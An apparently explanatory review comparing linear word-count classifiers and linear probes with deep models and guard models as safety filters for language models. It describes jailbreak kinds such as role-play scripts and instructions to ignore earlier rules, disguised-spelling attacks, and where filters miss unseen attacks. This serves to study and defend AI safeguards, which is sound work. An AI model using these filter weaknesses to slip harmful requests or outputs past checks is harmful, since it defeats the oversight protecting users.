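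They then used differential evolution to tune a separate SVM for each cluster. Their system classifies a new pair with the SVM of the cluster whose centre is nearest.

Majumder and colleagues needed 88 seconds for training, including the clustering, compared with 743 seconds for their own run of the single tuned SVM. Their method was about 570 times as fast as the network, which took 14 hours. Most of the gain over the single SVM probably comes from splitting the data, because the training time of an SVM with a kernel grows roughly with the square of the number of examples or faster. If it grows with the square, each of 13 equal clusters takes 1/169 of the original time, so all 13 take 1/13. The measured speedup over the single SVM was 8.4 times, which is plausible for unequal clusters and some extra work.

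The median F1 was 92, against 94 for the single tuned SVM. Majumder and colleagues consider this a tiny loss, although their statistical tests placed the two methods in different ranks. If F1 is roughly the share of correct answers, errors rose from 6% to 8%. That would be a bad trade for a safety filter, because the operator would save 11 minutes of training once, and the filter would make a third more errors for as long as it ran. The 13 classifiers would also be harder to read than one, even if each were linear.

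### Unequal tuning

The tuned SVM's win is weaker evidence for linear classifiers because the winning SVM may not have been linear. The search allowed three nonlinear kernels, and Fu and Menzies don't report which kernel won. If it was the RBF kernel, the classifier has no single list of weights for its input features. It also has to compare every new text with many stored training examples, so it runs more slowly than a linear classifier.

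The other problem is that Fu and Menzies tuned only the SVM. The 2016 team hadn't released the network at the time, so Fu and Menzies copied its scores and training time from the paper. With one score for the network and ten for the SVM, they couldn't make a proper statistical comparison. We also don't know how much better the network could have done with other settings. Giving it the same search would have taken more than three weeks for the first round alone, since training 40 candidates for 14 hours each takes 560 hours.

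Fu and Menzies would say this supports their case. Few researchers will repeat a 14-hour training run to see whether the result is stable, but anyone with a laptop can rerun the SVM. They recommend always trying a simple, well-tuned method first, because it adds only ten minutes to the 14 hours. That seems right, and quick training also helps an auditor who wants to retrain a filter and check the developer's results.

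But "equal effort" could mean equal computing time, which gives the SVM thousands of attempts for each attempt by the network, or an equal number of attempts, which gives the network far more computing time. Equal computing time is a sensible rule for a researcher with a small budget, but less sensible for the operator of a large AI system, who trains a filter occasionally and runs it on every exchange. That operator would want to know how well each method does after a thorough search, even if the network's search takes much more computing time.

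The original comparison was also unequal, but it favored the network. Xu's team had developed the network and ran the SVM as a baseline. They searched the SVM's settings so poorly that ten minutes of tuning later raised its F1 by more than 0.24. This is probably common, because researchers usually want to show that their new method works and have less reason to spend time tuning the old one.

### The same task with more data

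Xu also led a replication of both studies with Shirani and colleagues, *Prediction of Relatedness in Stack Overflow* (2018), in which the researchers could run the original network themselves. They found that the original dataset covered relatively few topics because its creators had mistakenly removed large groups of linked threads. The replication used 40,000 new pairs, five times as many as before.

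| Classifier | F1, original data | F1, new data | Training time, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.84 | 0.41 | 15 hours |
| SVM tuned by differential evolution | 0.89 | 0.50 | 38 hours |
| Linear SVM on four similarity scores | – | 0.52 | 3 hours |

The tuned SVM still beat the network, but both did so much worse than on the original data that neither would be much use. The earlier high scores were mostly due to an easy dataset.

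The SVM also lost its speed advantage. Xu and colleagues first ran the released code for more than a week without getting a result. They then split the work into parallel runs on a computing cluster, but the SVM still took 2.5 times as long as the network, which ran on a laptop. The 84-fold speedup originally claimed therefore depended on using only a few thousand training examples.

The third classifier in the table is better evidence for linear methods, because it used a linear kernel. Its input was four measures of how similar two threads are. One was the cosine similarity of their TF-IDF vectors, which is high when the threads share many distinctive words. The other three were "soft" versions that also count related words, so "error" in one thread can partly match "bug" in the other. Xu and colleagues tuned only C, with a simple grid search. This classifier had the highest F1 and took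 the least time, but they still consider it highly inadequate for such varied data.

The replication also suggests why the network did badly on indirect links. The network was trained to output a single similarity score for two threads, with a target of 1 for duplicates, 0.8 for direct links, a lower positive number for indirect links and 0 for isolated threads. Indirect links were therefore in the middle of the scale, where an error in either direction leads to a wrong class. The SVM learned the four classes directly. Part of its advantage may have come from this difference in problem setup, which is unrelated to the depth of the classifier.

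A year later, *Question Relatedness on Stack Overflow* (Shirani, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported the opposite ranking on its own dataset of 347,372 pairs. A different network, a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the words of a text in both directions, got an F1 of 0.75, against 0.59 for a linear SVM on similarity scores. On a smaller dataset from a related website, with 24,000 training pairs, the two methods were about level, at 0.88 for the network and 0.90 for the SVM.

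Shirani and colleagues think the network did better on the large dataset because it could make use of so many examples. The number of classes doesn't explain the difference, since the network still led by 0.91 to 0.70 when they reduced the large dataset to two classes, the same number as in the smaller one.

The SVM's features may partly explain why it fell behind. It had four similarity scores for each of three parts of a thread (the title, the body and the answers), or about a dozen numbers per pair. A classifier with so few inputs soon stops gaining much from more examples. An SVM with richer features, such as word counts, has thousands of weights to learn, so it might have gained more from the extra data and fallen less far behind.

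Shirani and colleagues also found text in the questions that revealed the answers. Some questions began with "Possible Duplicate:" and the title of the other question, which the website adds once users have marked a duplicate. The team removed such text from their own data and report that the 2016 dataset contained similar clues. They also cite a study in which removing the clues from similar datasets lowered a network's results by 20%. A classifier can score well by detecting these clues without learning how the questions relate, so two classifiers with about the same score on such data may just be equally good at detecting them.

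### Topics and sentiment

Unfair comparisons were a problem before deep learning. The 2001 survey *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* warned that comparisons between classifiers are reliable only when the same author runs them under carefully controlled conditions. Researchers had been comparing scores from different versions of a collection of Reuters news stories, and some versions were much harder to classify than others.

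*Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?* (2022), a review since expanded to include newer models, comes closer to this standard. It compares linear SVMs trained on TF-IDF word counts with fine-tuned encoders, using the same training and test texts for both. The encoders include BERT, the best known, which Google released in 2018, and DeBERTa, which is newer and usually stronger.

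| Test set | What the classifier predicts | Training texts | Linear SVM | BERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R8 | One of 8 news topics | 5,485 | 97.5% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| R52 | One of 52 news topics | 6,532 | 94.7% | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | One of 20 discussion groups | 11,314 | 83.4% | 87.2% | 87.6% |
| Ohsumed | One of 23 disease categories | 3,357 | 67.4% | 71.5% | 75.9% |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative opinion | 7,108 | 76.4% | 86.6% | 90.0% |

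The SVM nearly matches BERT on the eight news topics and trails it by ten points on film reviews. The gap on news looks larger when measured in errors, since the SVM makes about 55 on the 2,189 test stories and BERT makes about 43.

The review attributes this to word order, which matters much more for sentiment than for topics. A story that contains "barrel", "crude" and "OPEC" is about oil whatever order the words are in. But "not good, actually bad" and "not bad, actually good" contain the same words and express opposite opinions.

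Word order can't be the whole explanation. When the reviewers gave the SVM sequences of up to three words as extra features, its accuracy on film reviews rose by only one point, to 77.4%. Older networks that process words in order, including LSTMs and convolutional networks, scored between 77% and 82%. BERT and its successors brought a larger improvement, so a good part of their lead probably comes from what they had learned about language before fine-tuning. The training set has 7,108 film reviews, each a single sentence of about 25 words, so a word-count classifier gets only one or two examples of many words and none of some words in the test set. Nearly all of these words appear in the other texts BERT was trained on.

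This makes the Stack Overflow results less relevant today. The 2016 network belonged to the older generation, which an SVM could often match, so a tuned SVM that beats such a network might still lose to a fine-tuned encoder.

Other low-compute methods did worse than the SVM. fastText, a 2016 method that feeds the average of learned word vectors to a linear classifier, scored lower on all five test sets. So did XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, using the same kind of word counts as the SVM. A method that gives each text the label of its most similar training text, with similarity measured by how well the texts compress, scored only 43.5% on the disease categories. So among shallow classifiers on word counts, a linear one is a good candidate for matching a deep model.

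### How much tuning could change the record

The SVMs in the review probably aren't the best possible, because the reviewers left C at its default value of 1. They did tune the encoders, searching by hand over learning rates and batch sizes. The uneven tuning therefore favors the encoders, whereas in Fu and Menzies it favored the SVM.

The best value of C varies a lot between tasks. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026), which predicts how serious a reported software bug is, selected C = 0.1 for its linear SVM by grid search. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) tried 25 random candidates and chose C = 14.5. Xu and colleagues chose C = 100 for their linear SVM, although they used a very different kind of feature. Two of these three values fall outside the range of 1 to 50 that Fu and Menzies searched.

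Tuning probably wouldn't close a gap of ten points, though. In the document study, the linear SVM was properly tuned and still scored below BERT. A follow-up, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026), reports F1 scores of 89.3% for BERT and 87.0% for the SVM on about 16,000 documents, a highly significant difference across five rounds of testing. The SVM's training stopped before it fully converged, so the benchmark study treats its score as a lower bound.

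Deep models also perform worse when poorly tuned. The review found that published BERT scores on the same test sets varied widely between papers, from 60.5% to 73.5% on the disease categories and from 76.1% to 86.9% on film reviews. The reviewers think the lowest scores came from badly chosen settings, such as too high a learning rate, although the paper that reported them had also preprocessed its text differently.

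On film reviews, the SVM scored slightly higher than the weakest of these BERT models and more than ten points lower than the strongest. The reviewers conclude that published BERT baselines are often undertuned, so a claim that a linear classifier matches BERT needs checking against the best BERT result on the same data.

The same goes for larger models. The review lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned by other researchers, at 68.0% on the disease categories. The SVM with three-word sequences, which runs on any laptop, got 69.3%. But the Llama model may well have had room to improve, since the same researchers' BERT got only 65.7%, about six points below the reviewers' ordinary BERT and eight below their best one.

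### When a match is likely

In these results, a linear classifier on word counts nearly matches deep networks when individual words strongly indicate the label. The review found the same pattern when texts could have several labels at once. It used a network with one wide hidden layer on word counts, which isn't linear but also ignores word order. This network trailed BERT by 4 points on news topics and by 14 on Reddit comments labelled with emotions.

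Shallow classifiers also benefit from plenty of training data for the exact task. On a collection of economics papers with nearly a million training examples and 5,661 possible subject labels, the word-count network scored 45.4 and BERT 42.1. The reviewers suggest that a model trained from scratch may handle thousands of rare labels better than one pretrained on general text. However, T5, another encoder-based model, matched the word-count network, so the result is not a clear win for the shallow classifier.

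The amount of relevant training data can decide a comparison by itself. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compared word-count logistic regression with a small fine-tuned encoder called Laya on several tasks, and logistic regression won by 89.9% to 84.2%. Each logistic regression was trained on examples of its own task, while Laya was trained once, on a general set of 2,818 examples that included none for the human resources task. As the paper acknowledges, the comparison is uneven and doesn't show much about how Laya would do with the same training data.

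Some operators have a few thousand labelled examples of their own and must choose between training a cheap word-count classifier on them and using a general model trained on other data. The classifier may give better results, but it needs new examples for every new question, whereas Laya takes the question as part of its input.

Prompted language models show a similar split between topics and sentiment. In the review, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, was given 16 examples of each class in its prompt. It got 91.6% on the eight news topics, well below the SVM's 97.5%, and 89.2% on film reviews, well above the SVM's 76.4%. The SVM could learn how Reuters assigned its topics from thousands of labelled news stories, while GPT-3.5 had only a few examples. But GPT-3.5 needed little help to recognise a bad review. The film review result is more informative, because newer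 models would probably do better on both tasks. It shows that a large set of labelled examples doesn't make up for a poor choice of features.

For a linear classifier, detecting harmful text is probably harder than classifying topics and easier than classifying sentiment. Some harmful text has distinctive vocabulary, such as slurs or the names of nerve agents, and a linear classifier can learn those words from examples. But a historian's account of a chemical attack uses many of the same words as a request to carry one out, and telling the two apart requires more than knowing the topic. A linear classifier's score therefore depends heavily on the harmless texts in the test set. If they are mostly about cooking and homework, the task is close to topic classification, and a linear classifier should do well. *Baszta* (2026) describes its Polish safety task as largely lexical. On that task, logistic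 regression on word and character counts scored 0.868, compared with 0.911 for a fine-tuned encoder.

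## Testing word-count classifiers on harmful text

The word-count SVM nearly matched Gemma-2B in the easiest of three tests that Majhi and colleagues ran, where the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. The second test used prompts from sources left out of training, and the third used prompts disguised by altered spelling. Word-count classifiers came close to the deep models on familiar sources, did much worse on unseen ones, and seemed to do much better on disguised text.

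The first result holds up fairly well. The other two depend on which filters were trained on similar prompts, and the paper's appendices suggest that only some were.

### The prompts and the filters

Majhi and colleagues combined nine public collections of prompts. After they removed duplicates, 43,523 prompts remained, 55% of them malicious. Most came from four large collections dominated by jailbreaks in the narrow sense, such as role-play scripts and orders to ignore earlier instructions. The five smaller collections, which include AdvBench and HarmBench, mainly contain direct requests for something harmful.

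Three of the filters were linear SVMs. One used about 15,000 words and two-word phrases, one used about 5,000 short character sequences, and one used both. Two others were tree ensembles that also used word counts. The random forest combined the votes of 300 decision trees, while LightGBM added trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The deep models were DeBERTa, Gemma-2B and Mamba-130M.

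| F1 | Familiar sources | Unseen sources | Disguised spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words | 0.964 | 0.424 | 0.910 |
| SVM on characters | 0.959 | 0.388 | 0.933 |
| SVM on both | 0.964 | 0.379 | 0.932 |
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| Random forest | 0.960 | 0.114 | 0.939 |
| DeBERTa | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.927 |
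| Flagging everything | 0.697 | 0.985 | 0.697 |

### Familiar sources

On familiar sources, a linear classifier matched a fine-tuned encoder. The word-based SVM and DeBERTa each caught about 95.5% of the jailbreaks. The SVM wrongly flagged 81 of the 2,756 harmless prompts and DeBERTa about 90.

Gemma-2B did slightly better than both, with a recall of 97.1% and about 69 false alarms. When Majhi and colleagues say that classifiers needing little compute match it, they mainly mean LightGBM, which caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks and raised 68 false alarms. But LightGBM isn't linear. Its settings allowed up to 2,000 decision trees, so an auditor could not read it as a list of weights.

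A classifier needs few terms to do well on this test. Majhi and colleagues ranked words and two-word phrases by how strongly each was associated with the label, then trained logistic regression on only the top-ranked terms. Its F1 score was 0.784 with ten terms, 0.896 with 100, 0.935 with 500, and 0.962 with 20,000. A person could read all the weights in the 100-term filter in a few minutes.

This also suggests the test is easy. Majhi and colleagues shuffled all nine collections together before splitting them, so variations on one attack can appear in both the training and test sets. They checked that no text appeared in both, but their method finds only identical texts, so it would miss a role-play script that appears twice with a different request at the end.

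### What the savings amount to

Majhi and colleagues estimate the cost of a million requests at $0.17 for the SVM on words, $2.77 for LightGBM, $6.80 for Mamba, $7.68 for DeBERTa and $13.54 for Gemma-2B. They multiplied the time each filter takes per request by the hourly price of a rented machine. (The SVM's figure should be about $0.19 at the price they state, so Gemma-2B costs about 70 times as much, not 80.)

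These cost estimates are rough because Majhi and colleagues timed the filters on their own servers but used Amazon's prices for smaller machines. They also ran one request at a time. A graphics processor can handle many at once, so a busy operator would probably pay less per request for the deep models than estimated.

LightGBM is cheaper than Gemma-2B but no faster, taking 49 milliseconds per request compared with 48. The SVM takes 3.4 milliseconds. Its speed may matter more than its price for an output filter that keeps rescoring an answer while the model writes it.

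The price difference is small in absolute terms. An operator with a billion requests a month would pay about $13,500 for Gemma-2B and $190 for the SVM. On the familiar-source results, the SVM would save about $13 per million harmless requests but cause roughly 4,000 more false alarms, although the test is too small to measure that difference reliably. An operator that large would probably choose Gemma-2B. The savings matter more to someone who runs a small model on a phone or a cheap server with no graphics processor.

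### Unseen sources

For the second test, Majhi and colleagues trained on the four large collections and tested on the five small ones. The test set is skewed, with only 100 harmless prompts, so recall and false alarms are more informative than F1.

The word-based SVM caught 27% of the attacks, LightGBM 26% and the random forest 6%. DeBERTa caught 48% and Gemma-2B 67%, but these deep models also raised more false alarms. The SVM flagged about 7 of the 100 harmless prompts, DeBERTa about 19 and Gemma-2B a little over 20. Part of the gap in recall may therefore come from the thresholds. A lower threshold for the SVM would have raised its recall by an unknown amount.

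A word-count classifier fails here because a word that never occurred in training has no weight, so it adds nothing to the score. The toy filter from the start has weights only for "bomb", "recipe" and "bath", and a constant of −1.0. Any request without any of those words scores −1.0, which the sigmoid turns into a 27% chance of harm, whether the request is about nerve agents or tulips. In a real filter, the common words in the request also affect the score, but they do little to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

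A low score can mean that the text contains strong evidence of harmlessness or that the filter recognised almost nothing in it, and the score doesn't show which. This is a problem for an operator who wants to send only uncertain cases to a better filter. Majhi and colleagues call this failure confident miscalibration and report that 72% of the attacks received confident "harmless" verdicts.

The 72% figure (2,307 of 3,196 attacks) is probably too high. It seems to count every attack that the pipeline's low-compute stages let through, but "confident" here means a probability of harm below 35%. When Mamba was added to recheck the uncertain cases, it caught 397 of those attacks, so these can't have been confident errors. At most 1,910 attacks (60%) were, which is still more than half.

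A larger vocabulary didn't help either. Logistic regression trained on the four large collections got an F1 of 0.392 on the unseen sources with 500 terms and 0.303 with 20,000. The extra terms were probably specific to the training collections.

### Who had seen the unseen sources

Mamba, a small neural network, scored an F1 of 0.981 on this test, perhaps because it had already trained on the same sources. Majhi and colleagues used one trained version of Mamba for all three tests, and its training data appear to include the mix of all nine collections. That mix was a random sample, so it probably contained most of the "unseen" test prompts. This is a simpler explanation for the score than theirs, which is that Mamba detects the intent behind an attack, not just the wording.

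Majhi and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.997 for a Gemma-2B trained on the nine-source mix, but they say this isn't directly comparable with the word-count classifiers' results. An appendix about a different question includes the most useful comparison, a LightGBM model that also seems to have been trained on the mix.

| F1 on the "unseen" test | Trained on the four other sources | Apparently trained on all nine |
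|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |
| Mamba-130M | not reported | 0.981 |

The second column is no evidence that any of these models can handle new attacks. LightGBM, which doesn't use the meaning of the text, scores higher there than Mamba. There are only 100 harmless prompts, so flagging everything would score 0.985, and all four results are close to that.

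The first column is a fairer comparison, and the deep models clearly lead there. Gemma-2B still missed a third of the attacks, so it isn't a safe choice for unfamiliar attacks either. The test is also harder than what most operators would face, because the filters are trained mainly on jailbreak scripts and then tested on direct harmful requests. An operator would be unlikely to leave direct requests out of the training data, although new kinds of attack will always appear.

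Some results for ready-made guard models on this test look wrong. Llama Guard 3 again scored zero, even though the unseen sources consist largely of plain harmful requests, which it is meant to detect. Its harm categories may explain the zero on familiar sources, but here a mistake in running the model seems more likely.

### Disguised spelling

For the third test, Majhi and colleagues took the prompts from familiar sources and randomly replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, added typos and inserted invisible characters. LightGBM got an F1 of 0.948. The two fine-tuned deep models, DeBERTa and Gemma-2B, both scored lower than the 0.697 that a filter would get by flagging every prompt, with Gemma-2B at 0.687. DeBERTa flagged about three quarters of the harmless prompts, while Gemma-2B missed 44% of the attacks.

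Training data probably explain much of this result too. According to the paper, the filters train on normal text and are tested on disguised text. But the paper also lists a disguised training set, and the word-count classifiers in the main results seem to have trained on it. In the appendices, a LightGBM classifier that had apparently trained only on normal text scored 0.346 on the disguised prompts. A word-based SVM scored 0.492, even with Mamba rechecking its least certain cases.

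Gemma-2B seems to have been trained only on normal text. If so, the fair comparison is between its score of 0.687 and LightGBM's 0.346, and the deep model scores much higher. Mamba was trained on disguised text and scored 0.927, slightly below LightGBM and the SVM on characters.

Word-count classifiers can therefore learn to recognize a known disguise about as well as a small neural network can, if the developer adds disguised examples to the training data. Using character sequences helps because changing one letter turns a word into a different feature, or into none at all, but leaves some of its three-letter sequences intact. That is probably why the character-based SVM beat the word-based SVM on disguised text (0.933 against 0.910) but not on normal text.

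### Hate speech, toxicity and personal data

People used word-count classifiers for moderation long before chatbots needed filters. In 2017, for example, Ellery Wulczyn, Nithum Thain and Lucas Dixon trained them to find personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. Insults and slurs are distinctive words, so these classifiers should work well on this kind of text.

Majhi and colleagues trained their filters on about 549,000 texts labelled for hate speech. The best SVM got an F1 of 0.838, LightGBM 0.872, DeBERTa 0.889 and Gemma-2B 0.915. The SVM made about twice as many errors as Gemma-2B and had a false positive rate of about 18%, compared with Gemma-2B's 8%. The linear classifier was further behind the deep models than it was on jailbreaks, even though it had 20 times as many training examples.

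One likely reason is that people can express hatred without using slurs, and may quote slurs for other reasons. This causes errors in neural classifiers as well. In its developers' tests, *Baszta*, a Polish safety classifier built on a fine-tuned encoder, wrongly flagged between 39% and 52% of texts that quote or mention hate speech in order to object to it, depending on the type.

The toxicity results look like a tie. The SVM got an F1 of 0.603, Gemma-2B 0.600 and DeBERTa 0.598, after training on 1.5 million texts of which about 8% were toxic. But the SVM and Gemma-2B made very different errors:

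| Toxicity | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on words and characters | 49.7% | 76.7% | about 1.3% | 0.603 |
| Gemma-2B | 92.6% | 44.4% | about 10% | 0.600 |

The SVM missed half of the toxic texts, and Gemma-2B wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones. Majhi and colleagues had trained Gemma-2B to give extra weight to the rarer toxic texts, which pushes a model towards flagging more. We can't tell which filter is better without results at the same false positive rate. Majhi and colleagues report the highest score, 0.674, for LightGBM, but they computed it differently from the other scores, so it can't be ranked against them.

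Personal data were easy to detect, since an email address, for example, has a recognizable format whatever the sentence around it means. The SVM got an F1 of 0.989 and Gemma-2B 0.997, and logistic regression needed only ten terms to reach 0.988. The SVM missed 2.1% of the texts containing personal data and Gemma-2B missed 0.5%, and both raised very few false alarms. This is the clearest case for a word-count classifier, although Majhi and colleagues point out that simple pattern matching would do.

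With a separate small linear classifier for each type of harm, a developer can also update the jailbreak filter without changing the toxicity filter. Mamba, by contrast, got worse at detecting toxicity when Majhi and colleagues trained it first on hate speech, toxicity and personal data, then on jailbreaks. Its F1 on toxicity fell from 0.628 to 0.301 after the second round because the network overwrote some of what it had learned.

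### The Polish comparison

*Baszta* sorts Polish text into five categories of harm: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. It is based on HerBERT, a Polish encoder with 124 million parameters. Its developers also trained a logistic regression for each category on word and character counts to check how much of the task depends on vocabulary.

The scores of 0.868 for logistic regression and 0.911 for HerBERT are averages over the five categories on familiar data. If every decision counts equally instead, the gap widens, with logistic regression scoring 0.883 and HerBERT 0.959. Logistic regression then falls nearly three times as far short of a perfect score as HerBERT does.

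On 520 prompts from an outside source, the averages were 0.462 and 0.496. Baszta's developers take this as a sign that word counts can be surprisingly effective even on unfamiliar text. The test set is a poor basis for that conclusion because 97% of its prompts are about crime, only four are vulgar, and it includes no safe text. When the developers estimated the uncertainty of one HerBERT average on part of this set, the interval ran from 0.493 to 0.797, so a difference of 0.034 means very little. When every decision counts equally, HerBERT leads by 0.778 to 0.642, but a filter that gives every prompt only the crime label scores about 0.91.

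HerBERT's average on this set rises to about 0.70 if the developers choose its thresholds using some of the same prompts. But with those thresholds it flags all safe text as crime, so the developers were right to use the lower figure in the comparison. With the thresholds that gave the lower figure, HerBERT flagged 5.5% of safe text in a separate test. The developers don't give this rate for logistic regression, and an operator would need it before choosing that classifier.

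### AI answers

There is very little direct evidence on word counts for output filters, because none of the word-count results above comes from answers written by an AI system. The jailbreak tests use prompts, and the other tests don't separate out AI answers. Majhi and colleagues mention that John Hawkins and colleagues earlier compared logistic regression with a fine-tuned BERT, but that comparison was also about detecting jailbreaks.

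Researchers have large collections of labelled answers to work with. One of the largest is BeaverTails, whose test set has 33,400 pairs of prompts and answers. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), the language model Alpaca-7B wrote the answers and people labelled them using 14 categories of harm. But tests on such collections tend to compare deep models with each other. Zaratiana and colleagues, for example, compared their encoder only with much larger language models. Some tests, such as the one by Artificial Analysis, scored only prompts, even for guard models that can also classify answers.

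The deep models don't set a very high standard on answers. *RealGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores over five sets of answers, weighted by the size of each set:

| Guard model | F1 on AI answers |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12 billion parameters) | 64.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 65.1% |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 77.9% |
| Roblox Guard | 81.4% |

Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the harmful answers, and WildGuard caught 72%. A linear classifier trained on thousands of similar answers might well beat Llama Guard 3.

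A word-count classifier might work on AI answers for two reasons. Answers are often longer than prompts, which gives the classifier more evidence. Also, many of the harmless answers to harmful prompts are refusals, which use a small set of stock phrases. If the developer counts words in the prompt and the answer separately, a linear score can combine the two, so that dangerous words in the prompt raise the score and "I can't help with that" in the answer lowers it.

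The same shortcut could make the classifier look better than it is. If most harmless answers in a test set are refusals, a filter can score well by recognising refusals. It would then tend to misclassify a chemistry teacher's harmless answer about explosives, which contains dangerous words and no refusal. It could also pass an answer that begins with an apology and then gives harmful instructions. A classifier trained on BeaverTails might also learn patterns specific to the answers of Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and do worse on answers from current systems.

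A first test would be easy to run because the labelled answers are public and training a linear classifier on them takes little computing power. A useful test would train the classifier on answers from some models, evaluate it on answers from others, and report its false positive rate separately for refusals and for helpful answers.

### Which deep model is the rival

Guard models vary so much in performance that calling a classifier "as good as a guard model" means little unless the model is named. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested 14 neural filters on 79,331 texts. The share of harmful texts caught (recall) ranged from 16% to 84%, and F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.76. The largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion parameters, came second to last on both measures. DuoGuard, with 0.5 billion parameters, caught more than twice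 as many harmful texts.

Much of this spread comes from differences in what counts as unsafe for each model. Qwen Guard, which had the highest recall, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, which gave a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of about 46%. If they had counted it as safe, recall would have been 47% and the false positive rate about 7%, and the model would have dropped from first place to tenth.

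The labels are also a weak point, because for 85% of the texts they came from the scores of Perspective, an automated toxicity classifier. A guard model that disagrees with Perspective about mild profanity loses points even if its developers meant it to ignore profanity. That probably explains part of the poor result for gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught only 9% of the profanity.

Harsh and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.21, between a model's size and its recall. They tested only 14 models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7, and size may still matter a good deal. But other tests also include large models that do badly. In the comparison by Zaratiana and colleagues, the largest guard model, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, had the lowest average score on prompts, 69.6. Manohararajah and Thangarasa found that Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters,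 trailed their own company's 4-billion-parameter model by 13 to 15 F1 points in English.

Training data and policy probably explain more. *TRACE* (2026) lists the number of training examples for several guard models, and three of them seem to be among those that Harsh and colleagues tested:

| Guard model | Training examples | Harm categories | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) | 10,500 | 4 | 45% |
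| WildGuard (7 billion) | 86,759 | 13 | 74% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (8 billion) | 514,617 | 23 | 77% |

Across the three models, recall rises with the amount of data, the number of categories and model size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of each. A Polish comparison comes closer because it holds model size fixed. The *Baszta* paper compares its model with HerBERT-PL-Guard, another fine-tuned version of the same encoder. On one set of harmful prompts, HerBERT-PL-Guard had an F1 of 0.816 and Baszta 0.562, but HerBERT-PL-Guard had an advantage because the set's labels follow the categories it had learned. On a set of cyberbullying posts, Baszta had an F1 of 0.669 and HerBERT-PL-Guard 0.459.

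A linear classifier trained on an operator's own data and policy has an advantage over a guard model trained for someone else's. When Majhi and colleagues tested on sources seen in training, the SVM scored 0.964, WildGuard 0.709, and the best ready-made guard model 0.757. On unseen sources, WildGuard caught 83% of the attacks and the SVM 27%, although WildGuard also flagged about 40 of the 100 harmless prompts. An operator with enough labelled data to train a linear classifier could also fine-tune a deep model on it, so a fine-tuned model is the fairer comparison.

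## Linear classifiers on a language model's activations

A word-count classifier has no weight for a word that never occurred in its training data. A linear probe avoids this problem because its features are a language model's activations, which the model computes for any text. Google already uses probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, according to Kramár and colleagues. In a test at Anthropic, a probe performed almost as well as a fine-tuned language model with a tiny fraction of the computation.

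But a large network runs underneath every one of these probes, so their success is weaker evidence for linear classifiers than it seems.

### From activations to one score

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, which feeds into the next layer. To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, records these numbers and fits a weighted sum to the labels, usually by logistic regression. The model doesn't change. The developer has to decide which layers to use and how to get from a list of numbers for each token to one score for the whole text.

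Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, choose a single layer with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936. For each layer they compute

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ is the average activation of the unsafe prompts, m₀ is that of the safe ones, and S is a matrix that describes how much activations vary within each group. Of all possible weighted sums, this one puts the two groups furthest apart relative to the spread inside them. Ermellino and colleagues score 100 validation prompts this way, keep the layer with the highest AUC, and train logistic regression or an SVM on it. When they checked every layer, the one they had picked was consistently within 0.015 of the best AUC.

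The best layer to use is often in the middle of the model. Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, trained a classifier on each layer of several models and found that intermediate layers typically beat the last one. They suggest that the later layers are specialized for predicting the next token, which doesn't help with classification. Kramár and colleagues use the layer halfway through the model. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from all the layers into one long list. Their probe is still linear, and it got consistently worse when they used fewer layers.

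The simplest way to get one score per text is to average over the tokens:

z = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b

where xⱼ holds the activations at token j and n is the number of tokens. Averaging dilutes a short harmful passage in a long text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study from 2025, therefore also tried an exponential moving average. They give each token a score sₜ between 0 and 1, update a running average

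eₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × eₜ₋₁

and use the highest value it reaches. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and all of them score 0.1 except for three harmful ones in a row that score 0.9. The plain average is 0.102, but the running average climbs from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 and then 0.8. Taking the highest value means that the final score is no longer a linear function of the whole text, although each token's score still comes from a single weighted sum.

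They also tried a suffix probe, which adds a question to the end of the prompt about whether the text contains information that enables biological harm, and reads the activations only at the last token. They hoped the activations at that point would contain the information needed to answer. This takes more compute, because the model also has to process the question.

### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

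An output filter can't wait for the last token if it is meant to stop a harmful answer partway through. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues computes a score after every token,

zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

where ψₜ holds the activations of all layers at token t, W the weights and b the constant. During training, they first average the scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

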